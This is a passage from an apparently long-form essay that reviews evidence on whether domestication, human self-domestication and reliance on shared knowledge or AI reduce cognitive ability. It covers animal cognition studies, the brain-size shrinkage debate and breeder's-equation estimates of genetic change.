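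Pooling effect sizes avoids this problem. For each study, the analyst divides the difference between the two groups' averages by the standard deviation, which gives an effect size d. The pooled estimate is a weighted average:

d_pooled = Σ(d / v) / Σ(1 / v)

Here v is the variance of each study's estimate, so more precise studies get more weight. In the example, one study's estimate has a standard error of about 0.41, which is too large to distinguish a true difference of 0.5 from zero. Pooling ten studies reduces the standard error to about 0.13, which is small enough to do so.

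Small samples can't explain the whole tally. If domestication made no difference and every study used the usual 5% threshold, only about 2.5% of studies would favour each side by chance. If wild animals were better at everything, hardly any studies would favour domesticated ones. Domestication has probably improved performance in some species and tasks and reduced it in others, although unfair tests may account for some of the results and journals may prefer to publish differences. Averaging results from mazes, puzzle boxes and pointing tests together would then hide these differences, as a count does, so an analyst would have to pool each kind of task separately.

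### What makes a test fair

Bessa Ferreira and colleagues caution that results also depend on the animals' surroundings, their stage of development, what people bred them for and how the researchers tested them.

Captivity can affect an animal's performance without any breeding. *Captive jays exhibit reduced problem-solving performance compared to wild conspecifics* reports this difference between birds of the same species. Researchers who compare farm animals with free-living wild ones may therefore be measuring the effect of the farm. Tests can also underrate wild animals. Those that aren't used to people become stressed during tests and do worse than domestic ones, according to *Goats excel at learning and remembering a highly novel cognitive task*. *In what sense are dogs special?* (Lea and Osthaus, 2018) recommends raising domestic and wild animals in similar ways, but says that researchers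 have rarely done this except in some recent work on dogs and wolves.

A lack of motivation can also look like a lack of ability. *Wild genius* (Lewejohann, Pickel and colleagues, 2010) quotes a description, more than a century old, of guinea pigs trying to get food. A guinea pig would gnaw at a swinging door for five minutes without pushing it hard enough to open it. Even when extremely hungry, it would run out of ideas and sit down in a corner. This might mean guinea pigs are bad at solving problems, or only that they give up easily. Lea and Osthaus suggest presenting the same problem in several ways, so that a result doesn't depend on one test that happens to suit one species.

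The purpose of breeding may matter because most farmers never bred their animals to work with people. *Domestication and breeding objective did not shape the interpretation of physical and social cues in goats* compared wild goats with domestic ones, including goats bred for high production. All the groups were equally good at using physical clues and clues from people to find food. Findings about dogs may therefore not apply to animals bred for milk or meat.

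### Guinea pigs in a water maze

Lewejohann and colleagues tested guinea pigs in a pool, where the animals could not just sit in a corner. They compared 28 guinea pigs with 26 wild cavies, the guinea pig's wild relative. All the animals came from parents reared in the laboratory, which reduced the difference in upbringing. Each animal had ten attempts over five days to find a platform hidden two centimetres under the water, using shapes on the pool wall as landmarks.

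The guinea pigs took shorter routes to the platform than the cavies, even though guinea pigs have smaller brains for their size. They did not reach it significantly sooner, but the cavies swam faster, so time was a poor measure of how well an animal knew the way.

Five days later, the researchers removed the platform and recorded where the animals searched. Guinea pigs of both sexes spent more time than expected by chance in the quarter of the pool that had held the platform, but female cavies did not. The result for males is less clear, because male guinea pigs only just reached statistical significance and male cavies only just missed it. The researchers then moved the platform to the opposite side, a test similar to reversal learning, in which an animal has to abandon an answer that used to be right. By the second attempt, the guinea pigs were reaching the new position faster and by shorter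 routes than the cavies.

These results are evidence against a general decline in learning, but they don't prove that guinea pigs are more intelligent. Cavies react more strongly to stress, and being dropped into a pool is stressful, so the guinea pigs may have done better because they were calmer. Guinea pigs also learn associations faster than cavies, despite being less bold and less aggressive. We'd expect the opposite if bold animals learn faster because they explore more.

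### Dogs that look to people for help

Milius reports in *Wolves beat dogs at problem-solving test* that Monique Udell of Oregon State University gave wolves and dogs a closed plastic box with sausage inside. Eight of the ten wolves opened it, but only one of the 20 dogs did. The dogs spent much more time than the wolves did looking at a person who was present. When the person encouraged them, four of the shelter dogs opened the box, though still only one pet dog did. So at least some of the dogs that had failed could open it.

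Dogs may give up because people have solved problems for them all their lives. *The effects of domestication and ontogeny on cognition in dogs and wolves* (Lampe, Bräuer and colleagues, 2017) cites a finding that pet dogs living indoors rely on people's help more than those living outside. Genes may also contribute. Wolves have to search for and hunt prey, while early dogs probably scavenged waste around settlements, where food was easier to find. Selection for persistence and exploration may therefore have relaxed.

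A test that requires no persistence can help show whether dogs also understand less than wolves. Lampe and colleagues gave animals a choice between two containers, only one of which held food. They tested 12 pet dogs, as well as 12 wolves and 14 dogs that were raised and kept in the same way, in packs at the same research centre. In some trials, the experimenter hid under the table and gave only physical clues. For example, one container rattled when she shook it and the other was silent.

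Only the wolves used the physical clues to choose correctly more often than chance. The pack dogs did no better than the pets, so living in a family didn't seem to explain the dogs' poorer results. The dogs weren't simply paying less attention either, since the pack dogs watched the table longer than the wolves did.

This is some of the best evidence that dogs have lost a particular ability, but it isn't conclusive. The wolves may have learned more about how objects behave by exploring them more persistently throughout their lives. If so, selection may have changed only how much dogs explore, and dogs would understand objects less well because they had explored them less. The experimenter's disappearance might also have distracted the dogs. And although wolves did better than pack dogs overall, a statistical test did not show that the size of their advantage depended on the kind of clue.

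### Reading human gestures

Dogs are good at following a pointing finger to food, and many researchers have attributed this skill to domestication. Lampe and colleagues tested the same animals by looking or pointing at the correct container while calling for the animal's attention. Wolves, pack dogs and pet dogs all did better than chance, with no significant difference between them. When the person tried to reach or open a container without addressing the animal, none of the three groups could use her actions to find the food.

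The wolves probably succeeded because they had grown up with people and had a lot of training. Comparing pet dogs with wolves that have had less contact with people would confuse experience with inheritance. Dogs could still inherit an ability to learn faster. They seem to develop these skills earlier than wolves, even wolves that people raise intensively, and a test of experienced adults would miss that difference.

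The objection about unequal experience is even stronger for comparisons of dogs with apes and monkeys. Clark, Elsherif and Leavens (2019), in *Ontogeny vs. phylogeny in primate/canid comparisons*, reviewed nearly two decades of experiments with pointing and similar gestures. They found that the dog and primate studies differed systematically in how researchers had prepared the animals, whether a barrier separated the animals from the food, and which gestures people used. Any of these differences could explain the dogs' apparent superiority.

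### Modern breeds and older kinds of dog

Recent breeding may have enlarged some parts of dogs' brains that support flexible behaviour. *Brain–Behavior Differences in Premodern and Modern Lineages of Domestic Dogs* (Barton, Smaers and colleagues, 2025) compared brain scans of 72 dogs from modern breeds with scans of 13 "premodern" dogs, a group that included ancient breeds, village dogs and New Guinea singing dogs, which people have bred less intensively. The modern dogs had a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain involved in perception and planning, and a smaller amygdala. Cortex measurements predicted how trainable individual dogs were, and amygdala measurements predicted how fearful they were.

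Barton and colleagues suggest that breeders of the past 200 years have favoured dogs that behave flexibly and cooperate with people. This fits the earlier finding that younger breeds have larger brains for their weight. But premodern dogs are also domesticated, so comparing them with modern breeds doesn't show what happened when wolves became dogs. The premodern group may also be a poor guide to what older dogs were like, because it includes only 13 dogs from very different populations. And a dog may be trainable because it is more willing to do what people ask, not because it is better at solving problems. That willingness would help in a training class but not with Udell's box.

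### The Bengalese finch

The Bengalese finch is a cage bird whose song has become more complex under domestication. It descends from white-rumped munias that people brought from China to Japan about 250 years, or roughly 500 generations, ago. Breeders used the birds to foster the chicks of other species and later selected them for colour, but not for song.

A wild munia sings about eight different sounds in a fixed order, while its domesticated relative, the Bengalese finch, arranges short groups of sounds in an order that varies between performances. Part of the difference is heritable. When researchers swapped eggs between the two, the finches learned most of the munias' song, but the munias could not learn some parts of their foster parents' song. The brain regions that control song are also larger in Bengalese finches.

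In *Rethinking the natural selection of human language* (National Humanities Center, 2010), the anthropologist Terrence Deacon attributes the change to relaxed selection. In the wild, a munia's song has to identify its species and attract a mate. In a cage, where people decide which birds breed, a faulty song does no harm, so selection stopped removing gene variants that weakened the inborn pattern. As that pattern loosened, the song became more varied, and other parts of the brain began to influence it, including those involved in hearing, attention and learning from other birds.

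New mutations probably couldn't have done this in 500 generations. At the rate used in the earlier example, they would have broken only about 0.5% of the copies of any one gene. Deacon also mentions harmful variants that the birds already carried, which could have spread much faster in small captive flocks.

Selection on song may not have disappeared either. Female munias seem to prefer complex songs, so if females had some choice of mate in captivity, sexual selection could have made songs more complex once the songs no longer had to identify the species. Wild munias in Taiwan give some support to the idea that the need to identify the species keeps songs simple. Their songs are simpler where many birds of a related species live nearby, perhaps because females there need to tell the two apart. Breeders may also have changed the song by accident when they chose calm birds. Bengalese finches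 have about half the stress hormone levels of munias, and lower levels may allow the brain's song regions to grow larger.

### Did relaxed selection help language evolve?

Deacon proposes that something similar happened in human ancestors. Laughter and screams are largely inborn and tied to strong emotions, but babies babble when calm and can combine almost any sounds. If selection on inborn calls relaxed, more parts of the brain could have begun to influence the voice. People could then have learned to connect sounds with objects and ideas. Deacon (2017), in *Human Variability and the Origins and Evolution of Language*, compares this to gene duplication. When a gene has a spare copy, selection on the spare can relax, and it may change enough to acquire a new use.

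Several researchers raised objections in a discussion of the 2010 essay. The linguist Derek Bickerton accepted that relaxed selection could play a part, but only once a trait exists. Munias could already sing, so their descendants don't show how the first words arose. Another linguist, Tom Givón, argued that recently evolved abilities are often flexible because selection hasn't yet fixed the best version, and that their flexibility isn't evidence that selection relaxed. In his reply, published by the National Humanities Center, Deacon says that these flexible features are the ones most sensitive to relaxed selection. That may be true, but it doesn't establish which process made language flexible.

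The psychologist Liane Gabora pointed out that genetic drift usually reduces variety, whereas Deacon had said that it increases variety. Deacon accepted the correction and said that relaxed selection adds variety because more mutations survive. He also stressed that relaxed selection can bring parts of the brain into new combinations but does not build an adaptation by itself, because natural selection has to preserve and refine the useful combinations.

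Deacon's proposal is therefore still speculative as an account of language. The finches are better evidence for the narrower point that an animal can become more flexible while people protect it. But the change that made the Bengalese finch's song more varied also loosened the fixed pattern that helps wild munias recognise one another, so it could be a handicap in the wild even if it is an improvement in a cage.

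### What has changed?

The evidence doesn't support a general loss of intelligence, because wild animals don't do better at most kinds of problem. Domestication seems to have changed particular abilities, sometimes for the better. Of the possible losses described here, the dogs' trouble with physical clues is the clearest, but the evidence comes from one small experiment, and the dogs might have done worse because they explored less.

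Dogs and wolves differ much more strikingly in how long they persist at a problem and how readily they turn to people for help. This difference could matter as much as a loss of ability if no helper were available, and it raises a similar question about people who turn to AI. But we don't know how much of it is inherited. Researchers could test this by raising dogs and wolves with people who were friendly but never solved a problem for them. If the dogs still gave up sooner and looked to the people, the difference would probably be genetic. If they persisted as long as the wolves, other dogs must have learned to rely on help.

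## Did humans domesticate themselves, and have human brains shrunk?

Some researchers think that humans went through a change like the one that turned wolves into dogs, but without a breeder. According to their self-domestication hypothesis, aggressive humans left fewer descendants than calm ones, and this selection gave our species some of the traits of domestic animals. Separate research reports that human brains have shrunk since the last ice age. Together, these ideas don't show that a safer and more cooperative life has already made people less able, because the main proponents of self-domestication are trying to explain a gain in ability and the research on brain size doesn't measure ability.

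### How friendliness might have improved communication

*Survival of the Friendliest* (Hare, 2017) starts from an odd gap in chimpanzees' abilities. Chimpanzees know what a rival has and hasn't seen, and they recruit the most skilled helper when they can't get food alone. But they are bad at using a person's gestures to find hidden food, a skill human infants begin to develop in their first year. They also stop cooperating when one animal can easily take the whole reward.

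Hare proposes that selection for friendliness closed this gap in our ancestors. Calmer individuals could tolerate partners for longer, so they could use their intelligence to work together and learn from one another. The farm foxes provide some of the best evidence. Although nobody had bred them to follow human gestures, after 45 generations of selection for friendliness, kits from the tame line did this about as well as dog puppies of the same age, and better than kits from an unselected line.

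Both kinds of fox came from farms, so unequal experience of people is less of a problem here than in comparisons of dogs with wolves. The tame kits might have done better only because they were less afraid of the experimenter. Hare reports that both lines were equally motivated. Even if fear did explain the difference, the result would fit his argument if losing that fear let the kits use an ability they already had.

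In this account, people became better at communicating. Benítez-Burraco (2025) extends the claim to language in *How (and why) languages became more complex as we evolved more prosocial*.

The account also involves no provider, and it describes selection against a trait, not relaxed selection. An older version comes closer to the comparison with AI. Shilton, Breski and colleagues (2020), in *Human Social Evolution*, explain that the anthropologist Franz Boas attributed features such as the shorter human face partly to a protected environment and soft, processed food. They also quote Darwin's objection that nobody has ever controlled human breeding for long.

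### Who stopped the bullies?

Any account of selection for friendliness has to explain why aggressive males had fewer offspring. In most primates that live in groups with several males, the best fighter dominates the others and fathers more young than they do. Wrangham (2019), in *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, compares nine explanations and finds that most of them don't explain how such a male would lose his advantage. Even if women preferred gentle men, or hunters refused to work with a bully, a strong enough bully could still force himself on the women and take the hunters' meat.

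Weapons would have let weaker men kill a stronger man, but Wrangham thinks they came too early to explain a change he finds only in our species. People were making well-balanced spears at least 400,000 years ago, and other human species had weapons too. The earliest known fossils of *Homo sapiens*, which already have shorter faces and smaller teeth, are about 315,000 years old.

Wrangham's own answer, which builds on work by the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, is that once language was good enough, men who could not beat a bully one at a time could agree to kill him and choose a moment when he couldn't fight back. These killings would select against reactive aggression, the hot-tempered response to a threat or challenge, but not against proactive aggression, which is planned, because the killers relied on it. Anthropologists have recorded executions among mobile hunter-gatherers on every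 continent, and domineering men were common victims.

Chimpanzees also kill members of their own group, so Wrangham has to explain why this hasn't made them docile. In *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness* (2021), he examines 13 severe gang attacks on males. If chimpanzees were removing bullies, the top-ranking male should have been the usual victim, but he was an attacker six times and a victim only three times. Most attacks also seem to have arisen from quarrels and competition for rank, with little sign of planning.

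Wrangham notes that nobody has tested how many executions the hypothesis would require. The equation used earlier for the farm foxes gives a rough idea if we assume that each generation executes the most aggressive 1% of its men before they have children.

- The surviving men are on average 0.027 standard deviations less aggressive than all the men were.
- Women are not selected, so the average for both parents falls by half as much, about 0.013.
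- With a heritability of 0.3, the children's average falls by 0.004 standard deviations.

At that rate, a change of one standard deviation takes about 250 generations, or some 6,000 years. Wrangham's timescale allows at least 12,000 generations, so a much lower rate of killing could have been enough. But with selection that weak, aggression might not have declined at all if aggressive men who escaped execution had slightly more children than other men.

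Direct evidence that human aggression declined is poor. People fight within their groups hundreds of times less often than chimpanzees and bonobos do, but testing for a decline requires a comparison with earlier humans. One study of fossil skulls found head injuries in about 5% of both Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens*. Wrangham replies that hunting could have caused many of these injuries, and that our lighter skulls may break more easily. Both points are fair, but they don't show that aggression declined, so the hypothesis still depends on evidence from anatomy and genes.

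### Genes in common with domestic animals

*Self-domestication in Homo sapiens* (Theofanopoulou and colleagues, 2017) looked for genes that selection had favoured in both modern humans and domestic animals. The preprint, Boeckx (2017), reports that the human and domestic-animal sets overlapped more than chance would explain. According to Shilton and colleagues, 15 genes show signs of selection in both humans and dogs but not in wolves, and four of these are linked to domestication traits.

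An overlap like this shows that selection acted on the same genes, but not that it favoured the same trait. A gene that affects both temperament and bone growth could have spread in dogs because of its effect on temperament and in people because of its effect on bone growth.

Zanella and colleagues went further by testing what the gene *BAZ1B* does. As Wrangham describes it, *BAZ1B* regulates other genes that control the embryo's neural crest cells. The gene is less active in our species, so these cells form and migrate more slowly than they would have in Neanderthals. Wrangham says the effects on the face and temperament are those we would expect from self-domestication.

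This is the strongest genetic evidence for the hypothesis, but it depends on the disputed idea that changes in the neural crest make animals tame, and nobody can test the temperament of Neanderthals. The variants might have spread because of their effect on the face, or for some other reason. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* points out that the brain and the neural crest influence each other as they develop, so the human face may have changed along with the shape of the brain.

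### One set of traits or several?

The anatomical argument is that humans, like many domestic animals, have acquired shorter faces, smaller teeth, lighter bodies and smaller differences between the sexes. Sánchez‐Villagra and van Schaik (2019), in *Evaluating the self‐domestication hypothesis of human evolution*, object that there are too few studies of how fast these traits evolved, and how much they vary, to compare humans meaningfully with domestic animals. They also say the neural crest hypothesis would explain a great deal but is hard to test.

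Wrangham concedes that the traits might be separate adaptations unrelated to aggression, but he replies that only selection against aggression is known to produce the whole set. This argument works only if the traits do form a set, which Lord and colleagues doubt even in domestic animals. Each human trait also has a possible explanation of its own. For example, softer food could have led to smaller teeth.

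Shilton and colleagues accept that domestic animals have a "family resemblance", but think that selection in humans favoured emotional control, not docility. A docile man who is shoved in a crowd hardly gets angry. A man with good emotional control may be furious but hold back, and he can still fight if his group needs him to. Shilton and colleagues argue that people are more like the second man. They think this control developed first with mimicry and music and later with language, and that most of the traits behind human cooperation had evolved long before 300,000 years ago. They also point out that dogs cooperate with each other less well than wolves do, which makes dogs a strange model for human cooperation.

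The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since Hare also gives self-control a central place in human evolution, and Shilton and colleagues say they are extending his suggestion. But Wrangham had already objected to any account based on self-control alone, because a bully with excellent self-control would still gain from attacking his rivals. So although emotional control may describe human behaviour better than docility does, it doesn't explain what happened to such bullies.

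Brain size is inconclusive evidence for human self-domestication. *Has domestication shaped the evolution of the human brain?* (Hecht, 2025) evaluates the hypothesis from the perspective of neuroscience. One difficulty is that the brains of the tame farm foxes did not shrink. The figures that Shilton and colleagues collect for other animals also vary widely. Bonobos, which Hare and Wrangham also consider self-domesticated, have brains about 8% smaller than chimpanzees', while dogs' brains are about 28% smaller than wolves'. Human brains grew through most of the evolution of our genus. If self-domestication began 300,000 years ago and shrinks brains, the shrinkage took a very long time to appear.

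Researchers can also test the hypothesis by looking for the same pattern in other species. *Elephants as an animal model for self-domestication* proposes elephants as a third self-domesticated species, after humans and bonobos. Elephants are only distantly related to primates, so a similar set of traits would be hard to attribute to shared ancestry. But Wrangham observes that we can recognise self-domestication only by comparing a species with a more aggressive relative or ancestor, since a peaceful and sociable species may always have been that way.

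### A reduction 3,000 years ago?

The best-known recent study of human brain size rejects self-domestication as the cause of its decrease. DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021), in *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, compiled the volumes of 985 skulls of humans and their relatives from the past ten million years. They used changepoint analysis, which fits a line that can bend, to estimate when the trend in brain size changed. Brain growth sped up about 2.1 million years ago and slowed about 1.5 million years ago. Brains began to shrink about 3,000 years ago, with a confidence interval of 1,000 to 5,000 years ago.

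The fitted slope implies that brains shrank by about 11% in 3,000 years, but its standard error is so large that the shrinkage could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 19%.

DeSilva and colleagues argue that this is far too late for self-domestication, which its proponents date to about 300,000 or 80,000 years ago. They suggest instead that people came to rely on what other people knew and, later, on writing. If a group makes better decisions than any member could alone, an individual gains less from a large brain, so selection may favour a smaller one that uses less energy. Writing appeared about 5,000 years ago, and by 3,000 years ago the human population had grown from about five million to more than 100 million.

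DeSilva and colleagues use ants as their model for this, because an ant colony can solve problems that no single ant could. In one group of fungus-growing ants, species with larger colonies have smaller brains. But they also cite ants in which larger colonies are associated with larger brains, and weaver ants, whose complex societies are associated with larger brain centres for learning and memory. Ants are evidence that social life can change brain size, but we can't infer from them which way it would change in people. Ants also have relatively little use for the skills people need to deal with one another, such as working out what someone else is thinking.

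### The reanalysis and the reply

Villmoare and Grabowski (2022) reanalysed the data and found no reduction in brain size. Their main objection is that the skulls are very unevenly spread over time. More than half, 578, date from the last 100 years, but only 23 come from the crucial period between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago, from places as far apart as England, Mali and China. Farming and complex societies arose at different times in different regions, so a global sample can't show whether brains shrank when those changes happened. Also, 165 of the recent skulls belonged to Australian hunter-gatherers, who had not gone through the transition to farming and complex societies.

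Villmoare and Grabowski then restricted the data to our species and averaged the skulls from each century, so the last 100 years counted as a single point. They found no significant changepoint in the past 300,000 years or in the past 30,000, and concluded that human brain size has been "remarkably stable".

That conclusion is too strong. A century represented by one skull now counts as much as the century represented by 578. Individual brains typically differ from the average by about 140 cubic centimetres, roughly the size of the reduction in question, so averages based on one or two skulls could easily hide it.

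DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues make a similar objection in their reply, *Human brains have shrunk* (2023). They accept that their uneven sample may have made the reduction look more recent than it was. They removed a controversial nineteenth-century skull collection, corrected several errors and added 16 skulls from older periods, most of them 1,000 to 5,000 years old. In the revised data, 136 skulls of our species more than 11,700 years old average 1,458 cubic centimetres. The estimate of how much brains have shrunk since then depends on which modern average we compare with this figure.

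| Modern sample | Average (cubic centimetres) | Reduction from 1,458 |
|---|---|---|
| The reply's revised sample | 1,304 | 10.6% |
| Averages weighted by each continent's population | 1,328 | 8.9% |
| 5,288 skulls from 122 populations | 1,349 | 7.5% |
| Brain weights of people aged 20 to 30, converted to skull volume | 1,392 | 4.5% |

The reply's preferred average for the last of these sources is 1,335, based on adults of all ages. But brains shrink in old age and skulls don't, so the average for younger adults should be a better estimate of skull volume. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* gives an average of 1,499 for 29 skulls from the later part of the Old Stone Age. Using that as the early figure would make every reduction in the table larger.

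The reply also cites nearly 90 years of earlier research, most of which found a reduction. The regional studies address part of the criticism because they compare people from the same area. In one, which used 718 male skulls from China, estimated volume fell by 7.2% between the Bronze Age and the present. A survey of 20 populations on four continents found smaller skulls in 17. Brains have therefore probably shrunk since the ice age, by roughly 5% to 10%.

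The date of the shrinkage is much less certain. The reply reports that skulls from before 3,000 years ago are significantly larger than later ones, but at least 136 of the earlier skulls are from the ice age. The same difference would appear if brains had shrunk 10,000 years ago and stayed the same size since. A separate study of more than 14,000 skulls gives better support for a late date, placing most of the reduction in the last 3,000 years.

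### Smaller bodies, a warmer climate or worse food

Human bodies have also become smaller, and smaller people tend to have smaller brains. DeSilva and colleagues cite an estimate that the average person lost about 5 kilograms, which would account for only 22 cubic centimetres of lost brain volume. They think people lost 100 to 150 cubic centimetres in total, so the change in body size would explain between a seventh and a quarter of that, or a third of the smallest reduction in the table. They add that bodies began to shrink about 50,000 years ago, long before brains did. But *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* argues that brain size has followed body size through much of human evolution, so body size probably explains part of the change.

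Climate could have affected brain size by changing body size. *Different environmental variables predict body and brain size evolution in Homo* compared fossils from the past million years with reconstructed climates and found larger bodies in colder regions. People may therefore have become smaller as the ice age ended. This explanation would fit a reduction in brain size about 10,000 years ago better than one 3,000 years ago, but the same limit of 22 cubic centimetres applies unless climate also affected the brain directly. Jeffrey Stibel argued in a 2023 paper that climate affected brain size, and the reply cites his finding that brains were 10.7% larger in the late ice age than they have been since.

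Poor food and disease are another possible explanation for the smaller brains. People's health got worse after they took up farming, and children who are often hungry or ill may not grow as large a brain. That would be plasticity, not evolution. But brains also seem to have shrunk in some populations that never farmed, so farming can't be the whole explanation. Skull measurements alone can't show how much of the reduction is genetic.

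### Would a smaller brain mean less ability?

We can't infer much about ability from a smaller average brain unless we know what changed inside it. DeSilva and colleagues say that researchers don't yet know whether the whole brain shrank evenly or only certain regions did. One comparison of Neolithic and living Chinese people found that the brain had become lower in height, but the frontal lobe, which is important for planning, had become broader. A brain could also lose volume because the body had less muscle to control, or because brain cells used energy more efficiently.

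Even if size did affect ability directly, the effect could be small. Suppose that the two had a correlation of 0.2, and that differences in size caused all of it. If average brain size then fell by one standard deviation, which is about what the reply reports, average ability would fall by a fifth of a standard deviation. The average person today would still do better than 42% of the earlier population. Individual cases can be misleading, but Albert Einstein's brain converts to a skull volume of about 1,291 cubic centimetres, which is below every average in the table. (He died at 76, so his brain had probably shrunk with age.)

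Some researchers argue that people can't have become less able, because culture and technology advanced while brains were shrinking. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation* makes this point against the idea that bigger brains lead to better technology. It's a good argument against a simple link between brain size and what a society can achieve, but it doesn't rule out a loss of ability in individuals. If knowledge distributed across a group had replaced some ability in each person, the group would still have flourished, just as rice fungus flourishes while its bacteria make up for what it has lost.

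Villmoare also doubts that selection would have favoured smaller brains, saying in Advanced Science News' *No, the human brain did not shrink* that human survival depends too much on solving complex problems. That is a reason to expect humans to keep their problem-solving ability, but it would rule out a smaller brain only if solving those problems required the lost volume.

### Has external memory already cost people capacity?

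The self-domestication hypothesis does not support the idea that books, records or other people's knowledge have made individuals less capable. It concerns aggression and describes a process that would have begun long before writing, and its proponents believe that people became better at learning from one another.

The knowledge-sharing hypothesis comes closer, but it doesn't establish a loss either. DeSilva and colleagues say that groups may have reduced the need for some parts of individual intelligence. Their evidence is an uncertain date for the shrinkage, an analogy with ants, and a computer model in which small-brained agents that interacted did about as well as larger-brained agents on their own. *Shrunken Social Brains?* (2021) leaves open whether the human reduction is a case of "smart phone, dumb user", in which people would do worse without the group, or of "doing more with less",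 in which they would have the same ability in a smaller brain.

Writing is especially doubtful as a reason for brains to shrink. Three thousand years ago, most people couldn't read and many societies had no writing, so it could hardly have changed selection on brains across the world. Talking to other people is a more plausible form of external memory, because everyone does it. But people had been sharing knowledge through language since long before 3,000 years ago, so the hypothesis works only if larger populations had an effect that language alone did not.

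To show that relying on shared knowledge led to a loss of individual ability, researchers would need evidence that the reduction in brain size was at least partly genetic, that it came earlier or went further where people shared more knowledge, and that it weakened something a person can do alone. Ancient DNA might help show whether the reduction was genetic, and better-dated regional samples might help show whether it tracked shared knowledge. Weakened ability is the hardest to show, because researchers can't test the memory of people who died 5,000 years ago.

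## How fast could reliance on AI change human genes?

In a 2024 paper in *The Quarterly Review of Biology*, which he summarises in Live Science, Rob Brooks predicts that human brains may shrink as machines take over memory tasks. He treats people and computers as a mutualism, a relationship in which two species each provide something the other needs. He accepts the doubtful idea that writing and shared knowledge have already shrunk human brains, and thinks AI could continue the trend. He adds that smaller brains would make births safer for mothers and babies.

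Brooks says that forecasting both AI and evolution involves a lot of speculation and "the very strong possibility of being wrong", and his article gives no rate of change. *Pan-Evo*, a 2024 paper on the evolution of information, makes a similar argument but predicts that selection could take thousands of generations to have much effect, because variants for small brains are usually rare and recessive (a single copy does nothing).

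That estimate is reasonable for a single variant. If 1% of the copies of a gene are a recessive variant, only one person in 10,000 has two copies of it. Even if those people had 1% more children than everyone else, the variant would take about 5,000 generations to reach 2%. But brain size, like height, depends on a great many variants, many of them already common. Selection can change the average much faster by making each of these slightly more or less common.

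### The breeder's equation

Animal breeders predict this kind of change with the breeder's equation, which also lies behind the earlier calculation for the farm foxes:

R = h²S

The selection differential, S, is the average of the trait over all parents, counting each parent once per child, minus the average for everyone in their generation. As before, R is the expected change per generation and h² is the heritability.

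Suppose an ability has a heritability of 0.4 and the selection differential, S, is −0.05 standard deviations. The average then falls by 0.02 standard deviations per generation, so a fall of half a standard deviation takes 25 generations, or about 700 years. If people have two children on average, this S means that each extra standard deviation of ability goes with 0.1 fewer children.

The equation can mislead if the trait and the number of children are associated for reasons that aren't genetic. Suppose students put off having children, and family money alone decides who becomes a student. People with more schooling would have fewer children, so S would be negative, but no gene variant would become rarer. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring the variants themselves.

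### Selection in Iceland

Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, did this for 109,120 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1975. They gave each person a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many variants. They weighted each variant using data on the genes and schooling of 278,948 people from outside Iceland.

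Women with a score one standard deviation higher had 0.084 fewer children on average, and men had 0.054 fewer. Early births explain the difference. When children born to mothers aged 21 or younger were left out, the score had no association with how many children a woman had.

Kong and colleagues estimate that the average score fell by about 0.010 standard deviations per decade. They calculated a fall of 0.0104 from the number and timing of births, and 0.0122 by comparing people born in different years since 1940. Including people born earlier would have exaggerated the fall, because Icelanders with high scores live longer and so were more likely to be alive when the researchers collected samples.

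Among 1,577 Icelanders who had taken an IQ test, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 3.8 more IQ points. The fall in the score therefore corresponds to a decline of 0.038 IQ points per decade. But the score explains only 3.74% of the variation in schooling. The researchers calculated that the decline would be 0.30 points per decade if all the relevant variants explained 30% of that variation and the unmeasured ones had the same kind of effect on fertility and IQ as the measured ones.

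The larger figure depends on a strong assumption, which implies that the genetic component of schooling accounts for about half of the variation in IQ, though for only 30% of the variation in schooling itself. The part about fertility has better support. When the researchers built a weaker score from less data, it declined more slowly, by almost exactly the amount their method predicted.

The score reflects anything heritable that helps people stay in school, so it is also not a measure of intelligence. Icelanders with high scores also smoke less and have a lower body mass index. Among women who had only the ten compulsory years of schooling, those with higher scores still had fewer children, so time spent in education can't fully explain the difference. Kong and colleagues suggest that the score partly reflects a tendency to plan ahead and wait for rewards. It might also reflect upbringing,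 if parents who carry these variants give their children more help with schoolwork.

One of the variants is directly relevant to Brooks's prediction. It is associated with less schooling and a smaller volume inside the skull, and Icelanders who carry it have slightly more children. AI can't be the reason, since everyone in this analysis was born before 1976. A single variant is weak evidence about brain size as a whole, but it suggests that if researchers one day find selection for smaller brains, they shouldn't assume that AI caused it.

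### Other countries

Selection on schooling and test scores doesn't always go in the same direction. *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability* cites a study of Swedish men born between 1951 and 1967, in which those who scored higher on military tests had more children. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* found that selection on schooling went in opposite directions in men and women, as several Nordic and American studies had found.

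The Estonian study also cites data from Wisconsin, where both men and women with more schooling had fewer children, but a genetic predisposition to schooling was associated with fewer children only in men. Applying the breeder's equation to years of schooling would have predicted a genetic change through women that the genetic data did not support.

Kong and colleagues expect the strength and even the direction of selection to vary with social conditions. They point out that selection must once have favoured the variants linked to more schooling, and that the present trend may be temporary.

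### When selection only weakens

If AI made an ability less useful, but people who lacked it did not have more children than others, S would be zero and the average would decline mainly as new mutations built up.

Lynch (2016), in *Mutation and Human Exceptionalism*, explains why any one harmful mutation would become more common only slowly. A harmful variant settles at a frequency of about u/s, where u is the rate at which mutation creates it and s is the disadvantage it causes. If a new technology reduced the disadvantage from 1% to 0.1%, the variant would eventually become ten times as common. But it would take about 700 generations, or nearly 20,000 years, to get halfway to that new frequency.

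Many mutations together can have a faster effect. Lynch estimates that a newborn has about 100 new mutations, that at least 1% of them are harmful, and that each harmful one reduces fitness by about 1%. If selection stopped completely, fitness would therefore fall by about 1% per generation. He thinks the brain could decline faster, because thousands of genes affect it. He also suggests that societies that divide up mentally demanding tasks may already relax selection on individuals, though they may also favour other mental abilities. His figure of about one harmful mutation per newborn may be low. *Human deleterious mutation rate slows adaptation and implies high fitness variance* reports a conservative estimate of 2.1 and notes that some researchers argue for as many as ten.

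Chebib, Jonas and colleagues (2024), in *An estimate of fitness reduction from mutation accumulation in a mammal*, tested how accumulated mutations affect mice. They bred 55 lines for up to 21 generations, mating randomly chosen brother-sister pairs so that selection had little effect. For comparison, they bred mice from embryos frozen near the start of the experiment. The lines that had accumulated mutations had litters 3.6% smaller, a loss of about 0.22% per generation, although the confidence interval includes zero.

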